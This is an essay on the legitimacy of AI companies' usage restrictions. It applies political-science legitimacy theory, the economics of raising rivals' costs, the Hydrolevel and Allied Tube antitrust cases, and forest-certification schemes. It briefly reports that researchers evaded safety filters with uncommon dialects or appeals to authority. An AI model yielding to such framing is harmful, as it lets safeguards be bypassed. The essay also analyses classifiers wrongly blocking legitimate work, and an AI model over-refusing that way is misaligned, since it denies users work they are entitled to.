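# How AI companies' usage restrictions win or lose legitimacy with the people they bind

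## What makes a private rule legitimate to the people it binds

A usage restriction is any limit an AI company sets on who may use its models, how, or for what purpose. A company may forbid customers to write malware with its model, run software that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, or reserve its most capable model for organisations that have passed a check. These are private rules that no legislature votes on and the company can quickly rewrite, yet they determine what developers can build, what researchers can study and sometimes what a government department can do with software it has paid for.

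When a company blocks a use and gives safety as the reason, some of the people and organisations affected believe it. Others think safety is a pretext for building a lasting barrier to competitors. Both groups may well have read the same announcement, but they disagree about whether the company has the right to impose the rule, which is a disagreement about legitimacy. Political scientists have long studied why people accept the rules of governments and, more recently, those of private bodies such as certification schemes. Their vocabulary applies fairly well to AI companies, though not in every case.

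### Contracts, classifiers and access

Usage restrictions take three forms, which differ mainly in how the company enforces them.

The most familiar kind of usage restriction is a contract term. Companies list forbidden uses in a usage policy, which customers accept along with the terms of service or a model's licence. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 distinct prohibited uses across the policies of 30 developers. If a customer breaks the policy, the company may limit the number of requests they can make or close their account. It can enforce the policy this way only where it can see what customers do. Twelve of the 30 developers released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their main model for anyone to download, and a developer has few ways to monitor a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. Business customers will probably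 comply anyway, because they fear the legal risk, but Klyman doubted that a policy changes much about what the average individual does.

A safety classifier acts sooner, so nobody has to catch an offender afterwards. It is a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. The company then refuses the request or passes it to a less capable model, called a fallback. (Companies also train the model itself to refuse, with much the same effect for the user.) But a classifier makes mistakes. It flags some harmless requests as dangerous, which are called false positives, and it usually has only the text to go on, with little sign of who wrote it or why. It also misses some material it should flag. Klyman cites researchers who got past companies' filters by writing in uncommon dialects or by appealing to authority.

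Under access limits, a company withholds a model, or some of its abilities, based on who the user is rather than what they request. Alibaba Cloud's licence for its Qwen-VL model, for example, restricted use by firms with more than 100 million users. Verified access programmes do the opposite, lifting some restrictions for users who prove who they are and what they do. People wanted such programmes because researchers who tested a model for dangerous behaviour risked losing their accounts. Klyman's survey found that none of seven major developers with usage policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter about this.

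Klyman's counts date from April 2024, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's flagship model and Claude 3 was Anthropic's, so they show the companies' early policies rather than their current ones. All 30 policies banned unlawful content. Anthropic's named 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI's named 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named only 6. A longer list need not mean a stricter policy, since Klyman counted only the uses a policy spelled out, and a ban on unlawful content also covers uses it doesn't list. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, while 21 explicitly banned harm to children and child sexual abuse material. Klyman took the gap as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That inference is a little shaky, because child sexual abuse material is already illegal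 and so falls under the general ban, whereas a company that wants to ban lawful falsehoods has to name them.

Sixteen of the 30 developers barred customers from using the model to build a competing service, which bears directly on the suspicion that usage restrictions protect developers from competition. A customer could therefore find this ban in the same agreement as a ban on malware.

### The belief and the claim

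"Legitimacy" can mean that the people bound by a rule believe its maker has the right to impose it, or that they ought to believe so. *Beyond Black and White* (Gombert and Ruehle, 2024) calls the first meaning descriptive and the second normative. Arguments about companies easily confuse the two. Descriptive legitimacy depends on which people one asks, while normative legitimacy rests on reasons that should hold regardless of who is asking. Gombert and Ruehle checked the 20 most-cited articles on the legitimacy of private standard-setting bodies and found that 14 either left the meaning unclear or mixed the two. It is safest to use "legitimacy" for the belief and "normative legitimacy" for the claim that people ought to hold it.

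People can believe a company's rule is legitimate even though it prevents nothing, or stop believing in one that prevents a great deal, perhaps because the company explained it badly. Gombert and Ruehle also repeat an old observation from organisation studies, that an organisation may stray far from what society expects and keep its legitimacy because nobody notices. A hidden restriction, such as the limit on AI research behind the dispute over Anthropic in June 2026, has that protection only while it stays hidden.

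Even when software can enforce a rule, a company has reason to care whether users consider the rule legitimate. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) gives the standard argument for governments. People who think a government legitimate comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. Without that belief, a government would either fail to govern or have to build a police state. An AI company faces a milder version of the same choice. Users who reject a restriction can reword their requests until the classifier misses them, or switch to another company. The company can respond by monitoring users more closely, but that creates privacy risks and is unlikely to improve anyone's opinion of the rule.

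Scharpf argues that the more a rule takes from people, the stronger the justification it needs, which explains a lot about who complains. Nearly all customers lose nothing from a ban on instructions for making nerve gas, so the ban hardly needs defending. But a penetration tester, whose job is to break into clients' systems with their permission, can lose a day's work when a rule blocks code that exploits software flaws.

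### Input, output and throughput

Most of this literature uses Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. With input legitimacy ("by the people"), acceptance depends on how a rule came about and who had a say. With output legitimacy ("for the people"), it depends on whether the rule solves the problem it addresses.

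On the input side, Scharpf cites the Roman law maxim that someone who has consented to a thing cannot claim damages for it. AI companies can argue something similar, because every customer has agreed to the terms. Large customers can sometimes negotiate those terms. Klyman found that individuals cannot, and that developers wrote their policies without input from users or outside partners, apart from some early experiments in asking the public how models should behave. The consent is real, but it is consent to a take-it-or-leave-it offer and gives the customer no part in making the rule.

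The output side of legitimacy has two parts. The first is effectiveness, which means that people accept authority because it deals with problems they cannot solve alone or through the market. The second, which gets less attention, is that institutions must stop office holders from using their powers to benefit themselves and their friends. Democracies have courts, bills of rights and elections for this purpose. Users who accuse an AI company of using its restrictions as a moat are raising this second concern. They may accept that somebody should guard against misuse of AI, but object that this company profits from doing it. An AI company has few checks of the kind Scharpf lists, and hardly any that its customers control.

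When companies defend a restriction, they rely heavily on output. They say that although nobody voted for the rule, it prevents disasters. In a later paper, Scharpf argues that a good record on either output or input (the say people have in making the rules) cannot fully make up for a deficit on the other, at least in a democracy. Output is also hard to demonstrate here, because the evidence consists largely of attacks that did not happen.

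Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argues that input and output legitimacy leave out what happens in the "black box" between the demands that enter a political system and the decisions that leave it. Schmidt calls the missing third kind throughput legitimacy and judges it by accountability, transparency, efficiency and openness to consultation. The paper is about the European Union's internal decision-making. Users encounter a usage restriction when it is applied, so its throughput legitimacy depends on whether the company applies it openly and consistently and offers a way to appeal. That includes whether a user whose request fails learns which rule was applied, and whether two people who type the same thing get the same result.

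Early evidence on this was thin. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 developers, of which 10 described their enforcement in general terms, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave a reason when they acted against someone. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, but outsiders couldn't tell whether that was because users had followed the rules or because Google hadn't looked for violations.

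Schmidt concedes that the boundaries between the three kinds are blurry. Consulting an interest group can count as input or throughput, depending on when it happens. A company that asks security researchers to test a new classifier and then loosens it on their advice has arguably done some of both.

### Seven criteria, and where they fit badly

In *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, Mena and Palazzo (2012) broke the two original kinds of legitimacy, input and output, into criteria that an outsider can check. Multi-stakeholder initiatives are bodies in which companies, campaign groups and sometimes governments or unions set standards together, for example for clothing factories or fisheries. The criteria for input legitimacy are inclusion, procedural fairness, consensual orientation and transparency, and those for output legitimacy are coverage, efficacy and enforcement.

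The questions need some adapting before they apply to an AI company. Gombert and Ruehle have since asked, for each of the same seven, whether legitimacy is judged better by perceptions or by facts. They took the standpoint of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom a valid rule is one that everyone it affects could accept after an open argument among equals.

| Criterion | Mena and Palazzo's question for a standard-setting body | Counterpart for a usage restriction | What matters more, according to Gombert and Ruehle |
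|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Do representatives of everyone the issue affects take part? | Did affected users take part before the rule took effect? | Both |
| Procedural fairness | Does each group have a valid voice in decisions? | Could anyone outside the company change or stop the rule? | Facts |
| Consensual orientation | Does the body promote agreement? | Has the company ever changed a rule because users gave good reasons? | Perceptions |
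| Transparency | Can outsiders see how the body sets standards and how members perform? | Does the company publish the rule, its grounds and figures on enforcement? | Facts |
| Coverage | How many of the targeted firms comply? | Do other companies' models have the same limit? | Facts |
| Efficacy | Do the rules address the issue? | Does the restriction reduce harm, and how many harmless uses does it stop? | Facts |
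| Enforcement | Does anyone verify compliance and punish breaches? | Does the company apply the rule to everyone, its own staff included? | Perceptions |

Gombert and Ruehle choose between perceptions and facts partly by asking which mistake would be worse. For transparency, they think it is worse for the public to believe that a secretive body is open than to believe that an open body is secretive, so the facts should decide. For enforcement, they favor perceptions, because believing that rules are enforced makes members willing to follow them. That conclusion is easier to dispute in the case of AI, because a user who has just met a false positive has seen enforcement directly and doesn't need to rely on belief.

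The criteria can also conflict, as Mena and Palazzo point out. In the 1990s the Fair Labor Association, which sets standards for working conditions, brought companies, campaign groups, unions and universities together to discuss a code of conduct. The participants could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China, and the unions and some of the campaign groups left. An AI company might cite cases like this to argue against consulting anybody, on the grounds that consultation takes months and warns attackers about what is coming. That argument is reasonable for the exact settings of a filter for biological weapons, but much weaker for a general usage policy, which the company will publish anyway.

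A larger difficulty is that the scheme suits bodies with many members, whereas an AI company is a single firm that makes rules for its customers. In a multi-stakeholder initiative, such as the forest certification scheme that Mena and Palazzo use as their worked example, the companies that help write a standard must also follow it. An AI company has no chambers of members and no votes to weigh, so the criteria of procedural fairness and consensual orientation have little to apply to. Whether the rule-maker exempts itself becomes an important question, though it hardly comes up in the original scheme.

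AI companies' usage restrictions also differ from other private rules in how they can be enforced. Scharpf observed in 1998 that private associations depend on either voluntary compliance or the laws and enforcement machinery of the state. A classifier needs neither, because it can block a prohibited use directly.

A usage restriction tends to need the most justification when it has the best chance of working, because it covers only one company's customers. If a rival's model will answer the same question, the restriction prevents little harm, and the blocked user mostly just has to switch. The restriction may prevent harm when no other model is as capable, but then the blocked user has no good substitute.

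Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, argues that input, output and throughput legitimacy are the wrong tests for technology firms that act on the public at scale. Taylor would instead ask about domination, which combines an imbalance of power, dependence on the powerful party, and arbitrary use of the power. One example is Cash Paymaster Services, which distributed welfare payments in South Africa and used the data to sell recipients other products. After a court challenge exposed corrupt practices, the firm kept its contract because the state could not do without it. Most customers of AI companies are not that dependent on one company, because several sell comparable models and some models carry no use restrictions. But a business that has built its product on one model may find it hard to leave.

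### Why motives are hard to read

Much of the dispute over safety and competitive moats is about what the company really wants. Outsiders can seldom find out, partly because the same rule can both protect the public and hurt competitors.

The economist Bruce Yandle, a former executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the best-known account of this in a metaphor about bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains that Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on their Sabbath was evil, while bootleggers supported it because it closed the legal shops that competed with their moonshine. The bootleggers' interest alone might never have produced a law. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) traces the demand for helpful regulation back to the thirteenth century, when London weavers got relief through a provision on cloth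 in Magna Carta. Yandle wrote that industry and labour want regulators to protect them "from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093*, 2025).

The bootleggers-and-Baptists metaphor has limits as a tool for identifying motives. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude", and it offers no test for telling which party prevailed. Both parties may also be inside the same AI company, where safety staff and sales staff can favour the same restriction for different reasons. A spokesperson who cites safety may be sincere, but that doesn't establish which reason prevailed.

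Economists have worked out more exactly how a firm gains when its competitors' costs rise. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compared raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until a competitor gives up. Predatory pricing is expensive, and any reward comes late. A competitor whose costs rise has reason to cut output and raise prices straight away, so the firm that caused the rise can profit at once. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) added that the strategy can be profitable even if the competitor stays in the market.

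A safety standard can favor large firms even when its wording treats every firm the same. If a rule costs every firm $1 million a year, it adds 10 cents per unit for a firm that sells ten million units and $10 per unit for one that sells 100,000. Mena and Palazzo mention the same danger in multi-stakeholder bodies, where large companies may push for standards that small ones cannot afford.

A supplier can get a similar result by controlling something its competitors need. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, a 1987 article, describes the allegation that in 1914 the aluminium maker Alcoa made contracts with electric utilities that required them to withhold power from other aluminium producers. Alcoa bought no electricity under these contracts. AI is a fairly close parallel, because developers' products depend on a company's model much as a smelter depends on electricity, and some of those products compete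 with the company's own.

Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed judging exclusionary conduct by whether it puts competitors at a cost disadvantage large enough for the firm to raise its own prices, regardless of motive. This test is sensible for a court, but users still form opinions about motive, and they can base them only on what the company does and what it says about itself. Gombert and Ruehle say intentions are difficult to assess objectively for this reason.

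A costly signal can narrow the range of possible motives. It is an act that is credible evidence of a motive because someone without that motive would not pay for it. The logic fits in one line. Let *s* be the value that a company places on the harm a restriction prevents, *m* the commercial gain it expects from the restriction (damage to competitors, good publicity, a regulator who stays away) and *c* the cost in lost sales and annoyed customers. The company imposes the restriction if

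*s* + *m* > *c*.

If a restriction earns more in goodwill than it loses in sales, a company that cares nothing for safety would impose it too, so outsiders learn nothing about how much the company values preventing harm. If the restriction loses more than it earns, they learn that the company values the prevented harm at more than the difference. For example, a company that gives up $50 million in sales for $10 million worth of goodwill must value the prevented harm at more than $40 million, assuming its calculations were correct.

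Outsiders rarely know *c* or *m*, and a company has an incentive to emphasize the first and not mention the second. Still, the inequality helps to sort the evidence. Publishing a usage policy is almost no evidence of sincerity, since, as Klyman remarks, it costs a firm nothing if the firm does not invest in enforcement. Turning away a large paying customer, or holding the company's own researchers to the rule, is stronger evidence. But even a very expensive signal is evidence only of sincerity. A company can sincerely impose a restriction that does no good, and a company that profits from a restriction may have been right about the danger.

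### Five questions for the cases

For any given restriction, the theory reduces to five questions that outsiders have some hope of answering.

1. Who gains and who pays, and does the rule-maker exempt itself? This is the nearest that outsiders can usually get to motive.
2. Who had a say? A survey of the public, a week's notice to developers and a board with the power to overrule the company are very different amounts of input.
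3. Can users see the rule applied and contest it? A visible refusal with a reason and a route of appeal gives them something to argue with, and a silent fallback does not.
4. Does outside evidence show that the rule prevents harm? The company's own assurance counts for less here, since the company is the party under suspicion.
5. What did users do? They may have complied, complained, evaded the rule, applied for verified access or left.

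Evidence on the last question is the easiest to misread, because the most readily available material is angry social media posts, which are not a representative sample of affected users. Suppose that a classifier wrongly stops 10,000 people in a week and that one in a hundred posts about it. Those 100 angry posts are enough for a news story, but they don't show what the other 9,900 people think. Some didn't much mind. Others may have cancelled their subscriptions without saying anything, which is a stronger sign of disapproval than a post. People who accept a restriction have little reason to say so, while competitors have good reason to say that it shields the company from competition. Silence doesn't prove acceptance either, especially where users can't tell that a restriction exists.

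Surveys with a known sampling method would be better evidence, as would figures on appeals and cancellations. Klyman suggested asking users to donate their chat logs, surveying them about their experiences, or working with the companies to get enforcement data, but saw little sign that the companies would share it.

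## A boiler-safety code used against a competitor

An American lawsuit over boiler parts, which grew out of an exchange of letters in 1971, gave outsiders a rare look at the motives behind a safety ruling. By the time the case reached the US Supreme Court, one of the main participants had testified to the Senate and a revealing company memo had become public. Justice Harry Blackmun (1982) set out the facts in the majority opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp*.

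### The code and the new device

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit founded in 1880, had more than 90,000 members at the time of the case and published over 400 codes and standards. Volunteers from industry and government did much of the work. The codes were advisory, but 46 states and all but one Canadian province had adopted the code for boilers and pressure vessels. A manufacturer whose product didn't meet it would struggle to find buyers.

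If the water in a boiler falls too low, the boiler can overheat or explode. A device called a low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel. *Low Water Cut-Off Technology*, an article from the National Board, the organisation of American boiler inspectors, attributes a high percentage of the boiler incidents that kill or injure people to low water. Paragraph HG-605 of ASME's code therefore required every boiler to have an automatic cutoff, positioned to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, which shows the water level.

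McDonnell and Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for boiler fuel cutoffs for decades. Its device used a floating bulb that sank with the water and tripped a switch. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel entered the market with a fixed probe that stopped the fuel when the water dropped below it. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so the level at the probe can dip briefly even when the boiler holds enough. Hydrolevel added a time delay so that these dips wouldn't shut the boiler down. Early in 1971 the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, which had bought from M&M for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

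### One unofficial letter

M&M's vice president for sales, Eugene Mitchell, wanted a ruling from ASME that the time delay violated the code. He discussed this with John James, M&M's vice president for research. James was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code, and had played a leading role in writing it. According to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995), a teaching case from Texas A&M University, the two men had dinner in Chicago that April with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who agreed with their reading. Hardin was an executive at Hartford, a boiler insurer. The conglomerate ITT, which had a controlling interest in Hartford, bought M&M within the year.

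James drafted a letter to ASME asking whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy HG-605, and Hardin suggested changes. Both expected the wording to produce a negative answer. The letter went out under Mitchell's name and did not mention Hydrolevel. W. Bradford Hoyt, the ASME employee who served as secretary of the main boiler committee, followed the usual routine and passed it to the chairman of the relevant subcommittee, who was Hardin. ASME's procedures let a chairman answer without consulting the other members if the answer counted as "unofficial", so Hardin answered a question he had helped to write. Hoyt signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on ASME's stationery.

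Hardin wrote that a cutoff must operate "immediately and positively" when the water reaches the lowest visible part of the glass. He added that with a time delay, the water might fall to a dangerous level before the cutoff operated. The court of appeals later pointed out that the second statement does not follow from the first, because an installer can place the probe higher. For example, if the probe is an inch above the lowest visible part of the glass and the water falls half an inch during the delay, the fuel stops with half an inch to spare.

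M&M instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer, and in March 1972 its president demanded that ASME send a correction to anyone who might have received the original. By then James had replaced Hardin as subcommittee chairman. He stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion of the complaint, according to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp*, but he reported the outcome to the main committee and suggested the closing paragraph of the reply.

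In that reply, the committee "confirmed the intent" of the earlier letter but also told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays. In his paragraph, James warned that any delay must end before the water drops out of sight in the glass. The warning was sound engineering and a fair reading of HG-605. But the reply fell far short of the public correction Hydrolevel had asked for, and customers continued to resist the product.

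In July 1974 the *Wall Street Journal* described Hydrolevel's difficulties. An ASME committee investigated and concluded that all the society's officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped to write the original inquiry. His role became public in March 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee, and Hydrolevel sued within a few months.

### A sound text in the wrong hands

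This worked without any change to the code's wording. HG-605 was a reasonable rule, and regulators still use much the same wording. The South Dakota Legislature's *Low-water fuel cutoffs required*, for example, also specifies where the device must act and leaves the mechanism to installers. Time delays did not turn out to be unacceptable either. *Steam Boiler Controls*, a product sheet for cutoffs sold under the Hydrolevel name, advertises a 15-second delay as a way to stop boilers switching off whenever the water level fluctuates.

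M&M influenced how the code was interpreted, which was easier than getting it amended. It needed one of its own executives in the right position, a cooperative chairman and a procedure that let the chairman act alone. An amendment would presumably have gone before more people, some of whom might have asked why M&M wanted it. The letter was also a very inexpensive way to raise a rival's costs.

The letter did so much damage because people trusted ASME. Hydrolevel's customers had good reason to think the society knew about boiler safety, and no reason to suspect that a competitor had helped arrange its answer. They accepted the ruling as legitimate, in the descriptive sense, when it did not deserve their acceptance. Wide compliance with the rules of a company or standards body therefore does not show that it applies them honestly.

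A November 1973 memo is unusually direct evidence of motive. In it, an M&M executive recommended that the firm keep James on, crediting its success largely to his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and cited a market share of more than 70 percent. The executive was defending a colleague's job and may well have exaggerated James's achievements, so the memo is better evidence of what M&M intended than of how much of its market share it owed to James.

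### Why the society had to pay

M&M settled with Hydrolevel for $725,000, and Hartford settled for $75,000. ASME went to trial. Its officials thought the society had done nothing wrong, since it had gained nothing from the scheme, and they feared a settlement would encourage nuisance suits. In 1979 the jury put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and tripled the rest, as US antitrust law provides, for a total of $7.5 million. The court of appeals upheld ASME's liability but found the damages excessive.

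At the Supreme Court, ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved its volunteers' conduct or if they had acted for its benefit. Blackmun rejected both. The first condition would reward a society for not supervising its volunteers, since it could not approve conduct it didn't know about. The second was irrelevant to the purpose of antitrust law, because a competitor suffers the same harm whoever the volunteer meant to help. The majority relied instead on apparent authority, the doctrine that an organisation is liable for the acts of people it allows to appear to speak for it. ASME had let Hardin act with the weight of its reputation, and only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent a repetition.

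The decision was 6–3, but only five justices accepted this reasoning. Chief Justice Warren Burger would have held ASME liable on the narrower ground that, as the jury found, it had ratified the scheme afterwards. Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, thought the ruling unfair to a nonprofit society that received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. He argued that no procedure can stop a member determined to commit fraud, and that ASME might protect itself by no longer answering questions, which would make nobody safer. He was probably right about procedures, but this fraud took little determination because ASME's own rules let Hardin answer the letter by himself.

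A second jury then set the damages at $1.1 million before tripling. Legal fees were also in dispute, and ASME settled the case for $4.75 million. That was almost six times what M&M and Hartford paid together, although the scheme had served M&M. By then Hydrolevel had sold, for salvage value, everything it owned except the lawsuit.

Blackmun, writing for the majority, noted that nobody in this case was challenging a good-faith interpretation "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations". The Court said it did not have to decide such a case, so it did not promise immunity. Still, the remark gave standards bodies reason to think they could declare a product dangerous if they had evidence and their decision-makers had no stake in the outcome.

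### A vote that followed the rules

Six years later, in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a standard that competitors had influenced openly and without breaking its publisher's rules. The standard was the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments routinely adopt as law. Its publisher, the National Fire Protection Association, has members from industry, labour, insurance, medicine, government and the fire service.

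The code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, made a plastic alternative and asked the association to permit that too. An expert panel first refused and then agreed, leaving the decision to a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, arranged with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members solely to vote against plastic conduit. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* records that Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people.

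The steel companies' recruits included employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. In the oral argument transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, said the steel companies had 230 votes between them and the plastic conduit lost by 394 to 390. If all 230 voted against it, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164.

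A jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's process and awarded $3.8 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside. Antitrust law does not punish companies for lobbying a government, even for selfish reasons, and the judge thought an association whose code so many governments adopt was much like a legislature. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed 7–2, because the association was a private body and some of its members stood to gain from keeping competitors out. Allied could not defend itself merely by showing it had obeyed the association's rules, because a private standard deserves favourable treatment only if safeguards keep members with such interests from biasing it.

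Yet Allied may have had a point about safety. Frankel told the justices that there was scientific evidence that the plastic tubing was hazardous in a fire, and that both lower courts had acknowledged this. The association admitted the tubing to its code in 1984, but only for buildings of up to three storeys. Frankel was paid to argue Allied's side, but the limit suggests that the steel industry did not simply invent the concern.

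The law leaves room for genuine safety concerns by treating the argument separately from the vote. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission told the court of appeals that a company may generally give a standards body accurate technical information about the dangers of a competitor's product. Allied was free to present fire tests at the meeting, but it brought people to vote instead. The Court did not have to decide in either case whether the device was safe. It looked at who had made the decision and under what safeguards, which are mostly questions of input and throughput legitimacy.

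### What ASME changed, and whether the code survived

ASME's reforms addressed the weaknesses that M&M had used. According to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp*, at least five people must review an interpretation before release, up from two. The society publishes its replies to nonstandard questions, which only the inquirer and the committee used to see. Its letterhead for interpretations carries a notice that they may change and that anyone who considers one unfair can appeal. Staff and committee volunteers sign a pledge to follow conflict-of-interest guidelines, and every committee reviews its own work every two years, including whether it has served the public interest.

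ASME began publishing its interpretations before the Supreme Court ruled, and this soon helped catch honest mistakes as well. Blackmun cites a 1980 volume in which ASME reported that reviews had revealed technical errors in a few interpretations, which it then corrected. Some evidence suggests that ASME also enforces its conflict rules. ASME's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2016) announced that a hearing board of three past presidents had found a member in breach of them, though one case cannot show how many other breaches go unnoticed.

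The code kept its legal standing after the ruling. By 1984 it was law in 46 states, as many as before, and in all ten Canadian provinces. Kentucky Legislature's *Title 815* requires all new boilers to comply with it, and Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* (2026) incorporates it in a rule whose latest version took effect in April 2026. The National Board's *Synopsis of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Laws, Rules and Regulations* (2024) lists the ASME certification stamps that each state requires. The last ten states alphabetically, South Dakota through Wyoming, all require at least one.

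This is good evidence that governments went on trusting the code, but weaker evidence about the manufacturers, who have to comply whatever they think of ASME. Inertia probably also helped keep the code in use, since it ran to some 18,000 pages in 1982 and a state that lost faith in it would have had to find or write a replacement. The code's survival doesn't prove that the reforms saved it either, because boiler makers and regulators may have seen the affair as the misconduct of two men and never doubted the code itself.

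### One company is not a standards body

The legal lesson carries over to AI companies only in part. The jury found ASME liable under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Section 1 covers agreements in restraint of trade, and an agreement needs at least two parties. Powell objected that even Hydrolevel hardly fit section 1, because Hardin and James had worked for M&M's benefit and against ASME's interests. Two years later, in a case about a maker of steel tubing, Burger wrote for the Court that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under section 1.

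An AI company that decides by itself what its customers may do is therefore usually outside section 1. American law generally lets a single firm choose its customers and terms, including terms that stop customers from building competing models, unless it has a monopoly or is close to getting one. If several AI companies agreed on the same restriction, it might prevent more harm, but it would also look much more like the agreements that section 1 covers.

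People also expect different things from the two rule-makers. ASME had a reputation for neutral expertise, which M&M used against Hydrolevel. An AI company openly sells the product it restricts, so its customers have reason to be suspicious from the start. Those customers also tend to have more choice than Hydrolevel, which could not offer its device under another boiler code that buyers would accept.

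The problem of interpretation applies much better to AI companies. A usage policy may forbid malware in one line, but somebody has to decide whether a given security program counts, and somebody else sets how readily a safety classifier flags it. Either decision can change to a competitor's disadvantage while the published text stays the same. M&M had to get one of its own people onto an outside committee and win over the chairman, whereas the people who write an AI company's policy, interpret it and sell the product already work for the same employer.

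Such a company could copy most of ASME's reforms without a court order. It could publish its rulings on borderline uses, have several people review them, and let customers appeal to someone with no sales target. But the reviewers would still be its employees, and they would have to be willing to rule against it when a restriction helped its business.

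## Forest certification and its industry-backed rivals

Hydrolevel had only one boiler code to sell under, but timber companies that disliked the rules of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies responsibly managed forests, set up their own certification programmes. FSC and these programmes have competed for the same forests and buyers since the 1990s, so forestry has a long record of how people treat private rules when they can choose between them.

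Governments at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit could not agree on a binding forest convention. According to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007), this led many leading environmental groups to promote eco-labels instead. FSC came out of the failed negotiations and began work in 1993.

### How the label works

FSC's highest authority is its General Assembly, which has more than 1,200 members in over 90 countries, according to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between the global North and South. This system would have thwarted the steel companies that packed the electrical code meeting in 1980. If a timber company recruited hundreds of new members, they would only divide the economic chamber's fixed share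 into smaller pieces. But Mena and Palazzo cite research that found the weaker groups in FSC often had less influence than the rules suggest.

The members set ten principles, on subjects such as workers' rights, indigenous peoples' rights and forests of high conservation value. Each principle has more detailed criteria, 57 in all, which national groups adapt to local conditions. FSC leaves inspections to accredited outside auditors, called certifying bodies, who visit a forest before certifying it and return every year during the certificate's five-year term. If they find a breach, they issue a corrective action request, and a forest manager who ignores it can lose the certificate. The forest owner pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient.

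The label on a shelf or a box of tissues depends on a second kind of certificate, for chain of custody. Every business that processes or trades the wood needs one to pass on the claim that the wood came from a certified forest. FSC counted 68,037 of these certificates in 2025. A dishonest trader can still sell more "certified" timber than it bought, and FSC investigates high-risk supply chains to look for this. In October 2025 its members voted to evaluate, but not to adopt, a digital system that would track volumes for every certificate holder.

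### Why the industry wanted its own programmes

FSC gave companies a third of the vote on rules for land they owned or managed. The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade association, responded in the mid-1990s with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). European forestry associations followed in 1999 with a scheme now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). National bodies write their own forest standards, and PEFC endorses those that meet its benchmark, including SFI's.

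| | FSC | SFI | PEFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Environmental groups and their allies, 1993 | US trade association, mid-1990s | European forestry associations, 1999 |
| Who governs | All members, in three chambers with equal votes | A board with equal environmental, social and economic groups (18 seats in 2012) | National bodies and international members, many of them close to the industry |
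| Standards | Global principles and criteria, adapted nationally | One standard, mostly about management processes | National standards that meet a common benchmark |
| Certified area in 2025 | 171.4 million hectares | 144.9 million hectares, which PEFC includes in its total | 296.0 million hectares |

*Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025) describes PEFC's founders as wanting a more flexible, industry-friendly alternative. They were partly acting out of self-interest, but they also complained, reasonably, that audits designed for large logging companies were expensive for the families who own much of Europe's forest in small plots. PEFC's national approach can fit local conditions better, but it can also produce weak rules that mostly describe what the industry already does.

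PEFC's membership is broader than its critics sometimes imply. The member list it published in December 2025 (PEFC, 2025) includes a global union of building and wood workers alongside large producers such as Weyerhaeuser, Stora Enso and Suzano. It also includes the Indonesian paper group APP, even though FSC cut ties with APP in 2007 over the destruction of natural forest.

### Authority from the market

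A certification programme can't fine or imprison people who break its rules, as a government can. *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (Cashore, 2002) calls such programmes "non-state market-driven" governance and traces their authority to market demand. Their supporters persuade or pressure companies along a product's supply chain to demand certified goods, and a forest owner then has to comply or lose customers.

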